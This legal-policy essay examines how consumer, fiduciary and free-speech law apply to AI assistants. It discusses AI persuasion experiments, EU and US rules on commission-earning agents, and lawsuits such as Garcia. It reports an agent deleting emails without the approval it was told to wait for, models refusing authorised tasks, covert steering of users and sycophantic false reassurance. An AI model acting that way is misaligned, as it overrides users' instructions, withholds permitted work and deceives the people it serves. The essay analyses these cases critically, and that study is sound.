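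Article 13 of the proposal would ban harmful personalised pricing only if the trader can be reasonably certain that it is dealing with a child or a vulnerable person. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. An online shop could often say truthfully that it didn't know a customer was vulnerable, but this would be much harder for a provider whose assistant has stored the sentence "I've lost my job and have three months of savings". The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the draft article on advertising leaves it out.

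Industry groups have opposed redefining the consumer, arguing that companies know roughly what a reasonably observant person understands because courts have applied that standard for decades. If anyone might be vulnerable at any moment, they say, a company can't tell in advance what it owes each customer, and might have to treat all of them as unable to look after themselves.

This is a good objection to a general duty not to exploit vulnerability, especially one that applied even when the company could not have known about the vulnerability. It is much less convincing against specific prohibitions. A rule that an assistant may not use what someone said about money troubles to sell them credit is fairly clear, and nobody has to decide whether the person belongs to a vulnerable group. The asymmetry thesis seems more useful as a description of what companies can do to people than as a new definition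 of the consumer.

### How persuasive are assistants?

The thesis also makes the empirical claim that one side has an unusual ability to influence the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by comparing AI systems with human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

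Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points compared with a non-political chat, canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by about 13. Among participants who began on the opposite side, 48% ended up supporting the position after talking to AI, against 24–34% after talking to the different human groups. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

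The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had been coached against it disappeared. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable factual claims, and those with the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Thirteen averages aren't enough to prove that claims are what persuade people, but the experiment with the restricted AI also suggests it.

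Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The imbalance is partly in how much a person can check, since people can examine a debater's handful of claims during the conversation, but hardly anyone can examine 37.

These were paid conversations in which one side was trying to persuade the other. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the normal version,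 and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. The researchers translate these into shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a hypothetical ballot question, although the 1-point shift could easily be chance. The covert version mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage one. Even among people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

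People who used the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The instructions were deliberately restrained, so a more determined company could probably have a larger effect, but at a greater risk of losing users. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

An assistant's power over a user seems to be greatest on the questions the user brings to it. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a subject that most people never raised, so its results don't show that secret steering is generally weak. Someone who asks which novel to read or which flight to book has already asked for a recommendation. In that situation, covert nudging nearly tripled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

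In the open conversation, participants could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded a great many of them. Recognising an attempt at persuasion therefore gives little protection against it, and a standard that protected users only from influence they didn't expect would leave most of the chatbot's power to persuade unrestricted.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline limits the harm to someone's political views more than the harm to someone persuaded to sign a two-year instalment plan, who still has to make the payments.

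### Duties of loyalty

Fiduciary law is an older way of protecting people who must rely on someone more powerful. Fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, hold power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first or to act under a conflict of interest without the person's informed consent. A trustee who buys a house from the trust can be in breach even after paying a fair price, because courts don't trust anyone to bargain well for both sides.

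In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that collect personal information. He argued that people depend on these companies, reveal a lot to them and can't see what they do, much as patients depend on doctors, so the companies should not use the information against the people who provided it. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog extend the idea to design, arguing that a company should not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it.

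Assistants fit this idea better than the social networks for which Balkin developed it, because they give users advice and increasingly act for them, while social networks mostly show them things. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that companies that develop or deploy agents should owe users a duty of loyalty within the delegated task, especially in areas such as finance and health. Their example is Amazon's shopping agents, which can buy from other retailers without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Customers don't learn how these agents weigh their interests against Amazon's products, profit margins or advertisers.

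In the United States, a discussion draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, released in June, covers agents that users authorise to deal with large online platforms for them. An agent could not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes foreseeable harm, or is inconsistent with the user's directions or "reasonable expectations". It also could not use the user's data for advertising. Warner's office (2026) summarises this as a duty of loyalty.

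The draft addresses the worry that companies will use contract terms to override users' expectations. No contract or form of consent could waive the duties, and terms of service that conflict with them would not count in determining what the user could reasonably expect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced the bill in July. The bill is not law, and Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that arrangements the draft depends on, such as privacy and security protections, are not yet in place.

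The best-known criticism of information fiduciaries comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A doctor may occasionally be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but medicine doesn't depend on unnecessary tests. A company that makes its money from targeted advertising has interests that conflict with its users' interests every day, and its directors owe duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that real loyalty would require such a company to abandon its business model, while a weaker duty would change little and make the company look more trustworthy than it is.

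Balkin replies that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statute requiring loyalty to users would take priority. This answers the objection about shareholders but not the one about business models, which applies fully to an assistant that earns commissions. A provider funded by subscriptions has less of a conflict of interest, since it mostly gains when users are satisfied, though it may still be tempted to flatter them into renewing.

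Another criticism, from *AI Agents are not ready*, is that an AI system can't be loyal in the legal sense, because its behaviour results from training, the provider's policies and instructions that the user never sees. That is a good reason not to treat the software as a fiduciary. It is less of a problem for Genasci Smith and colleagues, who would place the duty on the companies that produce and deploy it. A company can decide whether a commission affects a recommendation, even if the model can't be loyal.

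Loyalty doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. In February 2026 a researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The agent had no interest of its own to serve, but it had failed to follow instructions, and lawyers treat following instructions as a separate duty. An agent can also be too cautious. In Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a test based on 47 scenarios, the model sometimes refused tasks that the user had authorised.

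### What the Digital Fairness Act proposal would require of agents

Article 26 of the European proposal would impose something close to a duty of loyalty for concluding contracts, though the proposal never calls anyone a fiduciary. Lawyers at the firm William Fry explain in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the article would apply to traders that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as buying something, without human intervention. This would cover both a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. An assistant that only recommends a laptop and leaves the user to buy it would presumably fall outside the definition.

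When consumers first use such a system, they must expressly choose one of three levels of autonomy:

- The consumer confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- The consumer confirms only contracts that meet criteria they have set, such as those above a certain price.
- The agent concludes contracts without confirmation.

Consumers can change the agent's autonomy setting at any time. If they have chosen to confirm a contract, the agent must show them the key information before they commit. Even consumers who choose full autonomy keep their ordinary consumer rights. In *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the proposal, the law professor Christoph Busch calls these rules particularly important and says they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases.

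Article 26(4)(b) overrides the chosen setting. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. An agent funded by subscriptions could work unattended, while one funded by commissions would have to ask before each purchase that earns a commission. This gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts, since users who want a fully autonomous agent will find the interruptions annoying.

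Article 27 eases the duties to provide information for purchases in which the seller also uses an automated system. This makes some sense, because no human is reading the seller's page at that moment. But the consumer then depends even more on their own agent to notice, for example, that a ticket is non-refundable.

Financial services fall outside Article 26. If the laptop's instalment plan counts as a financial service, the agent could arrange it without the safeguards that would apply to buying the laptop. Other European laws regulate credit and investments, and some are stricter. Under the EU's rules on investment services, a firm that describes its advice as independent can't keep commissions from third parties, even if it discloses them.

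### A commission on one of two flights

Suppose a traveller gives an AI agent full autonomy to book a good direct flight to Lisbon on Friday morning for up to €250. The agent finds two. One leaves at 7:10 and costs €190. The other leaves at 9:30 and costs €215, and its airline pays the agent's provider a commission of €18.

The agent can book the early flight straight away, because the provider receives nothing for proposing it. Before booking the later one, it must disclose the commission and wait for confirmation, even if the traveller hates early mornings and the later flight is the better choice.

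Now suppose the traveller would pay €10 extra to leave later. The later flight costs €25 more, so it leaves them €15 worse off, while the provider gains €18. The agent writes: "I've found a 9:30 flight for €215. We earn a commission on it. Shall I book?" The traveller is busy, sees that the price is within the budget and agrees.

The agent appears to have met the requirement to disclose and ask, but the traveller still doesn't know about the cheaper flight. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure by agents in general works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and that users may never see the options an agent rejected. It would help if the agent added, "There's also a 7:10 flight for €190, which pays us nothing." Lawmakers could require agents to mention the unpaid option whenever a paid one displaces it.

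A full duty of loyalty covers the choice as well as the disclosure, so the agent would have to choose as if there were no commission. If it would still have picked the later flight, it has acted loyally, and the confirmation takes the traveller a few seconds. If it would have picked the early one, the recommendation was disloyal, even if the traveller hurriedly confirmed it. The provider could also remove the conflict by passing the €18 on to the traveller, who would then be €3 better off with the later flight.

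A retailer's own assistant is harder to fit into Article 26, since the retailer profits from everything the assistant sells. A literal reading might require the assistant to ask before every purchase, which would rule out full autonomy even for routine orders such as washing powder. Customers know that a shop wants to sell its own goods, so a narrower reading would treat only hidden preferences, such as a supplier's payment to favour one brand, as conflicts of interest. Parliament and the member states could settle this in the final text.

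### What power adds to expectations

Many travellers already assume that booking services take commissions. If the agent picks the later flight to earn one, these travellers aren't surprised, so the agent has done nothing wrong under a purely predictive standard. It has still breached a duty of loyalty, because it served someone other than the traveller. The choice can also be wrong under a normative standard of expectations, but only if people are entitled to an agent that works for them, and the duty of loyalty explains that entitlement well.

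Power also matters when people know about a practice but can't do much about it. A user with two years of stored memories may fully understand a new policy on sales offers and still object that the provider waited to introduce it until leaving was difficult.

If a provider tilted its assistant's political answers and moved opinion by one percentage point, hardly any user could show that they had lost anything. Yet Velez and colleagues note that even effects this small could matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the companies behind the most persuasive models could gain influence just by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A test that looks at one user and one answer will miss this use of power, so public oversight has to address it.

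But wrongdoing doesn't require an imbalance of power. A hobbyist's free chatbot with fifty users can still deceive them. Having power also isn't wrong in itself, since patients can benefit from a hospital assistant that draws on far more medical knowledge than they have.

### An honest assistant that is very persuasive

A completely honest flight agent could disclose its commission, mention the early flight, and then give thirty accurate reasons for preferring the later one, covering the airline's punctuality, the legroom, the queues at the airport before seven and the effects of poor sleep. This could convince the traveller to book the later flight. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so an assistant that made only accurate claims would probably still be very persuasive.

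It is hard to find a law that this agent breaks. If the thirty reasons left out something important about the later flight, such as a baggage fee, that would be a misleading omission. Otherwise, the traveller has more information than most people get. The agent may be in a position of power, but supplying reasons isn't obviously pressure, and it would be odd to hold that accurate information limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. The American unfairness test requires a substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and the traveller could have chosen the other flight. The GDPR might apply if the agent had chosen its reasons using what it knew about the traveller's weaknesses, but it would give anybody the same reasons.

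Thirty reasons may overwhelm people instead of informing them, since nobody can weigh that many claims in a few minutes and the sheer number may make a case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data don't show which explanation is right. Banning persuasion because it works too well would also rule out much that people want, such as an assistant talking someone into seeing a doctor about chest pain.

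A duty of loyalty can distinguish the doctor case from the flight case. The assistant that argues for seeing a doctor uses its persuasive power for the user, while the flight agent uses it for the provider and costs the traveller €15. Honesty does not excuse this, so an honest and very persuasive assistant can still be disloyal. However, providers mostly have no legal duty of loyalty outside regulated professions and the few situations that Article 26 would cover.

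When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to shorter messages at a human pace, it was about as persuasive as a skilled person, which suggests one way to limit the advantage. But that would make the assistant slower and less informative for everyone. It seems better to restrict one-sided persuasion only where the provider stands to gain from the answer. For example, the agent could give its best argument for the early flight before it asks the traveller to confirm the later one. The provider would lose very little by this if the later flight really is the better choice.

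## Where the legal tests fail for model outputs

Consumer law can apply to an assistant that sells flights, but it barely applies to answers about why Rome fell, whether a new tax is fair or how to reply to a difficult brother, however misleading those answers are. That gap comes from the scope of the statutes, so a designer who borrows the legal test can close it by applying the test to every answer. For the same reason, showing that a statute doesn't apply doesn't show that the standard itself is flawed. Other gaps remain because the tests rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models, such as the assumption that many people see the same statement from a company.

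### Answers that sell nothing

The UCPD covers commercial practices, meaning conduct by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Suppose a paying subscriber asks whether public works shortened the Great Depression, and the assistant presents one school of economists' view as settled. The subscriber could argue that, because the provider sells answers, a misleading one is directly connected with supplying the product.

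A comparison with books suggests that this argument would fail. A publisher that prints a false page count on the cover misleads customers about the product. But if the book's author misjudges the Depression, the mistake is part of the product, and hardly anyone would call it an unfair sales method. Courts would probably treat most of an assistant's answers about history or politics the same way, as the content of the service. They would have less reason to do so when an assistant describes its own price or something its provider sells.

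The answer would also have to affect a transactional decision. Article 3(3) of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would make this easier to show, because continuing to use a service would count as such a decision. A steady slant might keep someone subscribed even if a single wrong date doesn't. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more willing to return to a chatbot. If an assistant tells supporters of every party that their own party is right, and some keep using it for that reason, the provider has arguably influenced a decision the proposal would protect.

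The subscriber would still have to show a commercial practice. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, the new rules on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation apply only to the extent that these are commercial practices towards consumers. Some assistants, such as one that a ministry offers to explain benefits, may have no trader behind them. These limits do not restrict designers, who can write one rule that covers what the model says about both the Depression and a laptop.

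### Developer, shop and customer

Suppose a furniture shop licenses a model from a developer and tells it to promote a €90 protection plan for sofas. A customer asks, "So it'd cover my dog chewing the arm as well?" The assistant replies, "Yes, you're fully covered," which is false. The developer had trained the model to be agreeable, the shop had not given it the plan's terms, and the customer had asked a leading question.

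The customer can hold the shop responsible because it made the sale through its own assistant, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected an airline's attempt to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. What the developer owes is harder to decide, because the shop can't inspect the training and the developer can't foresee every instruction a shop might write. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a business which fine-tunes a leading model for its customers could face FTC action even if it can't control many features of the underlying model.

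American courts have begun to deal with similar chains of responsibility. In a ruling that Techdirt reported in August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer under the federal hacking law, though it can be difficult to say which person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a companion chatbot, the judge allowed claims that Google could be liable for allegedly helping to develop the product, as Value The Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the makers of a product and of a defective component can both be liable for the full injury, but the directive doesn't cover a €90 plan.

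Testers can often separate the contributions by changing one thing at a time. Suppose that when the customer asks neutrally and nobody has told the model to sell, it wrongly says in 2% of conversations that the plan covers dogs. A leading question raises the figure to 6%, and adding the shop's instruction raises it to 30%. Most of the problem then comes from the shop, but the developer still has a reason to act on the 6%, because customers often ask leading questions. Sometimes causes interact and their contributions can't be separated so clearly, but the parties can share the cost by contract, and the customer doesn't have to wait for them to resolve their dispute.

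A design norm depends much less on who is liable. The developer can train the model not to agree with things it has no basis for, and the shop can supply the terms, whichever of them a court would hold liable.

### Are outputs protected speech?

The US First Amendment restricts the government's power to punish speech, so providers have an obvious defence if an assistant's outputs count as speech. The best-known test of that defence is *Garcia*, in which Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app.

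On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she also allowed a claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices to proceed, but not a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

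The judge left open whether outputs are protected. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech "at this stage", but she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive them. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question in this case. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the order with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested outputs could be expressive speech.

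The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the judge failed to account for the expressive nature of AI output and relied too heavily on a Supreme Court justice's separate opinion. The concern extends beyond companies' rights. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that, if outputs had no protection, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

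In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a private company's choices about how to select and present other people's speech can themselves be expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the possibility that this does not hold when an AI model makes the choices. The ACLU (2026) takes the middle position that AI models have many uses and only some of them are protected speech or editorial activity.

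In most cases that consumer law covers, it may not matter much whether a model's output counts as protected speech. American law has never protected fraud or misleading advertising, so a provider couldn't defend a false claim about a sofa plan by calling it speech. The speech defence is strongest for an answer about an election, which consumer law would rarely cover. The difficult cases are conversations that do serious harm without selling anything, and courts are still working through those.

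A provider that voluntarily adopts the standard raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains the government. If a company's design choices are expression, its choice to train an assistant to be candid is protected too.

### Federal policy on "truthful outputs"

US federal policy has also complicated the states' role. In 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". That December, in Executive Order 14365, he directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

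The result was the July 2026 draft policy statement, which the FTC's commissioners approved for comment 2–0. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes its central claim, that companies are likely to deceive users if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this claim even to companies that steer their systems to comply with a state law. The FTC considers such a law "impliedly preempted" (overridden, although Congress never said so) to the extent it conflicts with federal rules.

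Its main target is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state repealed the original rules against "algorithmic discrimination" before the draft appeared. The FTC argues that the revised law raises similar concerns because AI companies might be liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way.

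Suppose a staffing firm uses an assistant to rank job applicants. The developer is worried about Colorado law and adjusts rankings that would otherwise put older applicants at the bottom. The firm thinks the rankings use only the firm's criteria. On the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the firm, and Colorado law does not excuse the deception.

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) replies convincingly that deception lies in the mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so the developer can satisfy both laws by adjusting the rankings and telling the firm. The FTC itself accepts in its draft that truthful statements about a model's aims can prevent deception. Arnold & Porter mention the possible counterargument that state laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. But courts generally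 presume that Congress did not mean to displace state consumer protection law, and Sayyed notes that they give limited weight to an agency's views on preemption when the agency hasn't adopted them through formal rulemaking.

The draft therefore gives little reason to doubt ordinary state consumer law, since a statute that forbids deception can hardly force a company to deceive. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) notes that all fifty states have statutes similar to Section 5, and these generally let consumers themselves sue. A state rule that requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine should also be fairly safe, since it adds information without changing an answer.

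Sayyed also objects that the draft applies its principle in only one direction. Its examples of improper steering involve aims such as "equity", while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce unlawful material. When an undisclosed safety rule limits a response, the user also gets something other than what they asked for. Sayyed would treat all undisclosed aims alike and ask for evidence of what consumers expect. Many users probably expect an assistant to refuse to write malware, but the FTC would have to show that they do.

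The FTC's ambitious theories have met resistance before. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes the agency's 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. The FTC appears not to have adopted a final version of the AI draft since comments closed. Even a final statement would describe how the agency intends to enforce the law and would not bind the courts.

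### One misleading answer in two hundred

Even as a design norm, the test is hard to apply to model outputs because they vary. Advertising law developed around statements that many people see. Researchers can find out what an advertisement implies with a copy test, in which they show it to a sample of consumers and ask what they took from it. But an assistant may give different answers to two people who ask the same question, or to one person who asks it twice, so there is no single statement to show an average consumer.

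The FTC's draft deals with this by treating the companies' marketing as the relevant statement. It interprets the marketing as a promise that AI systems aim for the best output possible, and measures every answer against that promise. Sayyed objects that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, and that companies have said different things. The draft also cites a figure that people accept AI outputs unchecked over 90% of the time. As Sayyed says, this may show that people rely on assistants, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the assistants.

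European law can treat a single answer as a commercial practice. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, which cost him about €18. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading commercial practice even though it affected only one person and the company hadn't meant to mislead him.

This solves the customer's problem but creates one for the provider. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a year about possible purchases and gives a misleading answer in 0.5% of them, or 500,000. If each misleading answer is a separate infringement, no provider could operate lawfully, because nobody knows how to bring the rate to zero. If a court looks only at the typical conversation, the provider has committed no infringement, because 99.5% of conversations are fine.

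If errors occur at random at this rate, a user who has ten such conversations a week has about a 93% chance of receiving at least one misleading answer within a year. An inspector who samples 200 conversations still has about a 37% chance of finding no misleading answers.

Half a million misleading answers could be an accident, a defect or a practice, depending on how they arise:

| How the 500,000 answers are distributed | Most natural description |
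|---|---|
| They fall at random over all subjects, and favour the provider about as often as they hurt it | Accident |
| They all concern refunds, which come up in a million conversations, so half of the people who ask about refunds get a misleading answer | Defect |
| Nearly all of them exaggerate products that earn the provider a commission | Practice |

The overall rate is 0.5% in every row, so a regulator can learn very little from it alone. In the refund case, the assistant misleads far more than the "significant minority" the FTC looks for, if the agency counts only people who asked about refunds. In the commission case, the direction of the errors is strong evidence that something about the provider's business causes them, even if nobody instructed the assistant to exaggerate.

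"Defect" has a looser meaning here than in product liability law. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive counts software as a product but, according to its preamble, not information. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant's bad advice is information, like the horseradish tip, or a malfunction of the software that generated it.

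Even random errors are not entirely accidental, because the provider chooses when to release a model and how much to spend on improving it. If each misleading answer costs a user €10, the 500,000 misleading answers cost users €5 million a year. If the provider knows of a change that would halve the error rate for €1 million, refusing to make it would save the provider that amount and cost users €2.5 million a year. Individual errors would still be unpredictable, but the provider would largely be deciding how many occur.

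That calculation resembles the American unfairness test, which weighs an injury against its benefits and is hard to apply precisely. Gillis and colleagues tried to turn the test into measurable criteria for algorithms that decide on loans. They found that existing guidance doesn't settle what counts as a substantial injury, when people can reasonably avoid one, or how to weigh it against the benefits to business. Lending is a fairly simple case because a loan has a price, unlike a misleading answer about a school or an operation.

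Arnold & Porter explain that the FTC's draft covers deliberate steering but not mere errors, although misrepresenting how often errors happen may still violate Section 5. This is a sensible minimum, because anyone could check the claim of a provider that advertised one misleading answer in a thousand and delivered five. But it leaves out the refund case, where nobody deliberately steered users and half of those who asked received a misleading answer.

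Personalised answers make the average-consumer test even harder to apply, because each answer is written for one person. A court could instead ask how a reasonable person who had told the assistant the same things would have understood the answer. The UCPD already goes partway towards this by judging a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on an average member of that group. Because the standard would be based on the user's messages, it would hold the provider only to information it could have taken into account, even if the provider can't predict what each user will believe.

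### Influence that builds up

Consumer law tests a practice by its effect on a particular decision, such as signing a contract, but some influence builds up without one. Suppose a user complains to an assistant most evenings for four months about a friend who keeps cancelling plans. The assistant sympathises each time and never suggests what the friend might be dealing with. By the end of the four months, the user and the friend no longer speak. None of the replies contained a falsehood or pressured the user, and no single reply ended the friendship.

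Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that chatbots could damage users' mental health in this way over "weeks, months, or years". The EU's AI Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from conversations that each seem insignificant. Labels don't help much either, because people can become attached to something they know is artificial. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the Eliza chatbot in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with a version that mostly turned their own words into questions.

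There isn't much evidence on how strong the effect is. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion about basic income had little effect, but the subject rarely came up, whereas the friend comes up nearly every night. The experiment also measured opinions about a policy, which may respond differently from feelings about a person.

The law sometimes judges a pattern of behaviour as a whole. Harassment often consists of acts that would be trivial on their own, and Article 9 of the UCPD lists persistence among the signs of an aggressive practice. A court could look at four months of replies together, but it would then have to decide whether the assistant caused the break in the friendship, which could have had other causes. A provider could measure the average effect by comparing thousands of users who had different versions of an assistant, but that wouldn't show what happened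 to this user.

A designer can train the assistant to bring up the friend's side now and then without having to prove causation. But someone still has to decide how often it should do so, and over what period to judge whether it has been one-sided. The assistant can detect the pattern only if it has some memory of earlier conversations, and remembering all of them would mean storing four months of somebody's private complaints.

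### Questions without an agreed answer

A test for misleading statements assumes that someone can establish the truth, which isn't possible for many requests. Sayyed argues that the FTC can't find a "best output" for requests such as advice about a marriage, a draft of a persuasive essay or a judgement on a contested historical question. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the agency has misunderstood how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

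Answers to contested questions still contain checkable claims. Suppose a tenant asks whether to vote for a cap on rents. The assistant would mislead the tenant if it invented a study, said that economists agreed on a point where they don't, or presented its answer as impartial when a landlords' association had paid for it. One can identify any of these faults without deciding whether the cap is a good idea. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to matters of this kind, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named.

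Some influence on the tenant would remain, because the assistant has to put one argument first and choose between describing the policy as "protecting tenants" and "controlling prices". Giving each side the same space isn't always fair, because the evidence is sometimes much stronger on one side.

Users' expectations don't provide a neutral baseline for such choices, because people tend to see bias mainly in chatbots that challenge them, as Rathje and colleagues found. If a regulator asked tenants and landlords to describe a fair answer about the rent cap, it might get two incompatible standards. Both groups could probably accept that an assistant shouldn't hide who paid for an answer or how uncertain the answer is, so the test is useful for those questions, but it can't determine which argument the assistant should put first.

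### Role-play

In role-play, users ask for false statements. Judging the overall impression is enough when the user steps out of the story, as when someone tells an assistant playing a Victorian surgeon that their chest pain is real, but it may not be enough for users who never step out.

The complaint in *Garcia* alleges that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). One of the chatbots imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. The boy who talked to it may well have known, as an adult fan would, that the character was invented, but the attachment still mattered to him.

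Belief in fiction comes in degrees. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died, and someone can know that a companion is software and still arrange their evenings around it. A test for false beliefs may find none, so in these cases it is more useful to ask whether the assistant exploits the user's feelings than what the user believes.

It is also hard to tell from the text alone when a user has stopped writing fiction. A novelist writing in the first person about despair and a teenager in real trouble might type much the same sentences. Briefly dropping character to ask whether the novelist is all right only interrupts their work, whereas staying in character with the teenager is a more serious mistake because the assistant may miss a chance to get them help. Constant interruptions would ruin the fiction for everybody, so the assistant should consider what else it knows, particularly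 the user's age. This judgement is more about risk than deception, and a provider may have to make it without knowing what the user believes.

### People outside the conversation

An assistant can do what its user expects and still harm someone else. Krook describes a British man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth and whose chatbot assured him that he was not mad and would succeed. The man may have had no complaint about those replies.

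In a Florida lawsuit, the widow of one of the people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about his plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's request yet.

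Reasonable expectations help very little in deciding a case like this, because the victim had no relationship with OpenAI, read none of its notices and relied on none of its answers. The dispute is about what the company could foresee and whether it owed strangers a duty of care, which are questions of negligence law.

False statements about people are a less extreme example. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could complain about the murder story under data protection law because it was about him, but a test of whether ChatGPT had misled its user would only have protected him indirectly. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. That makes sense if the harm comes from readers believing a story, but it makes a person's protection depend on how sceptical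 the reader is.

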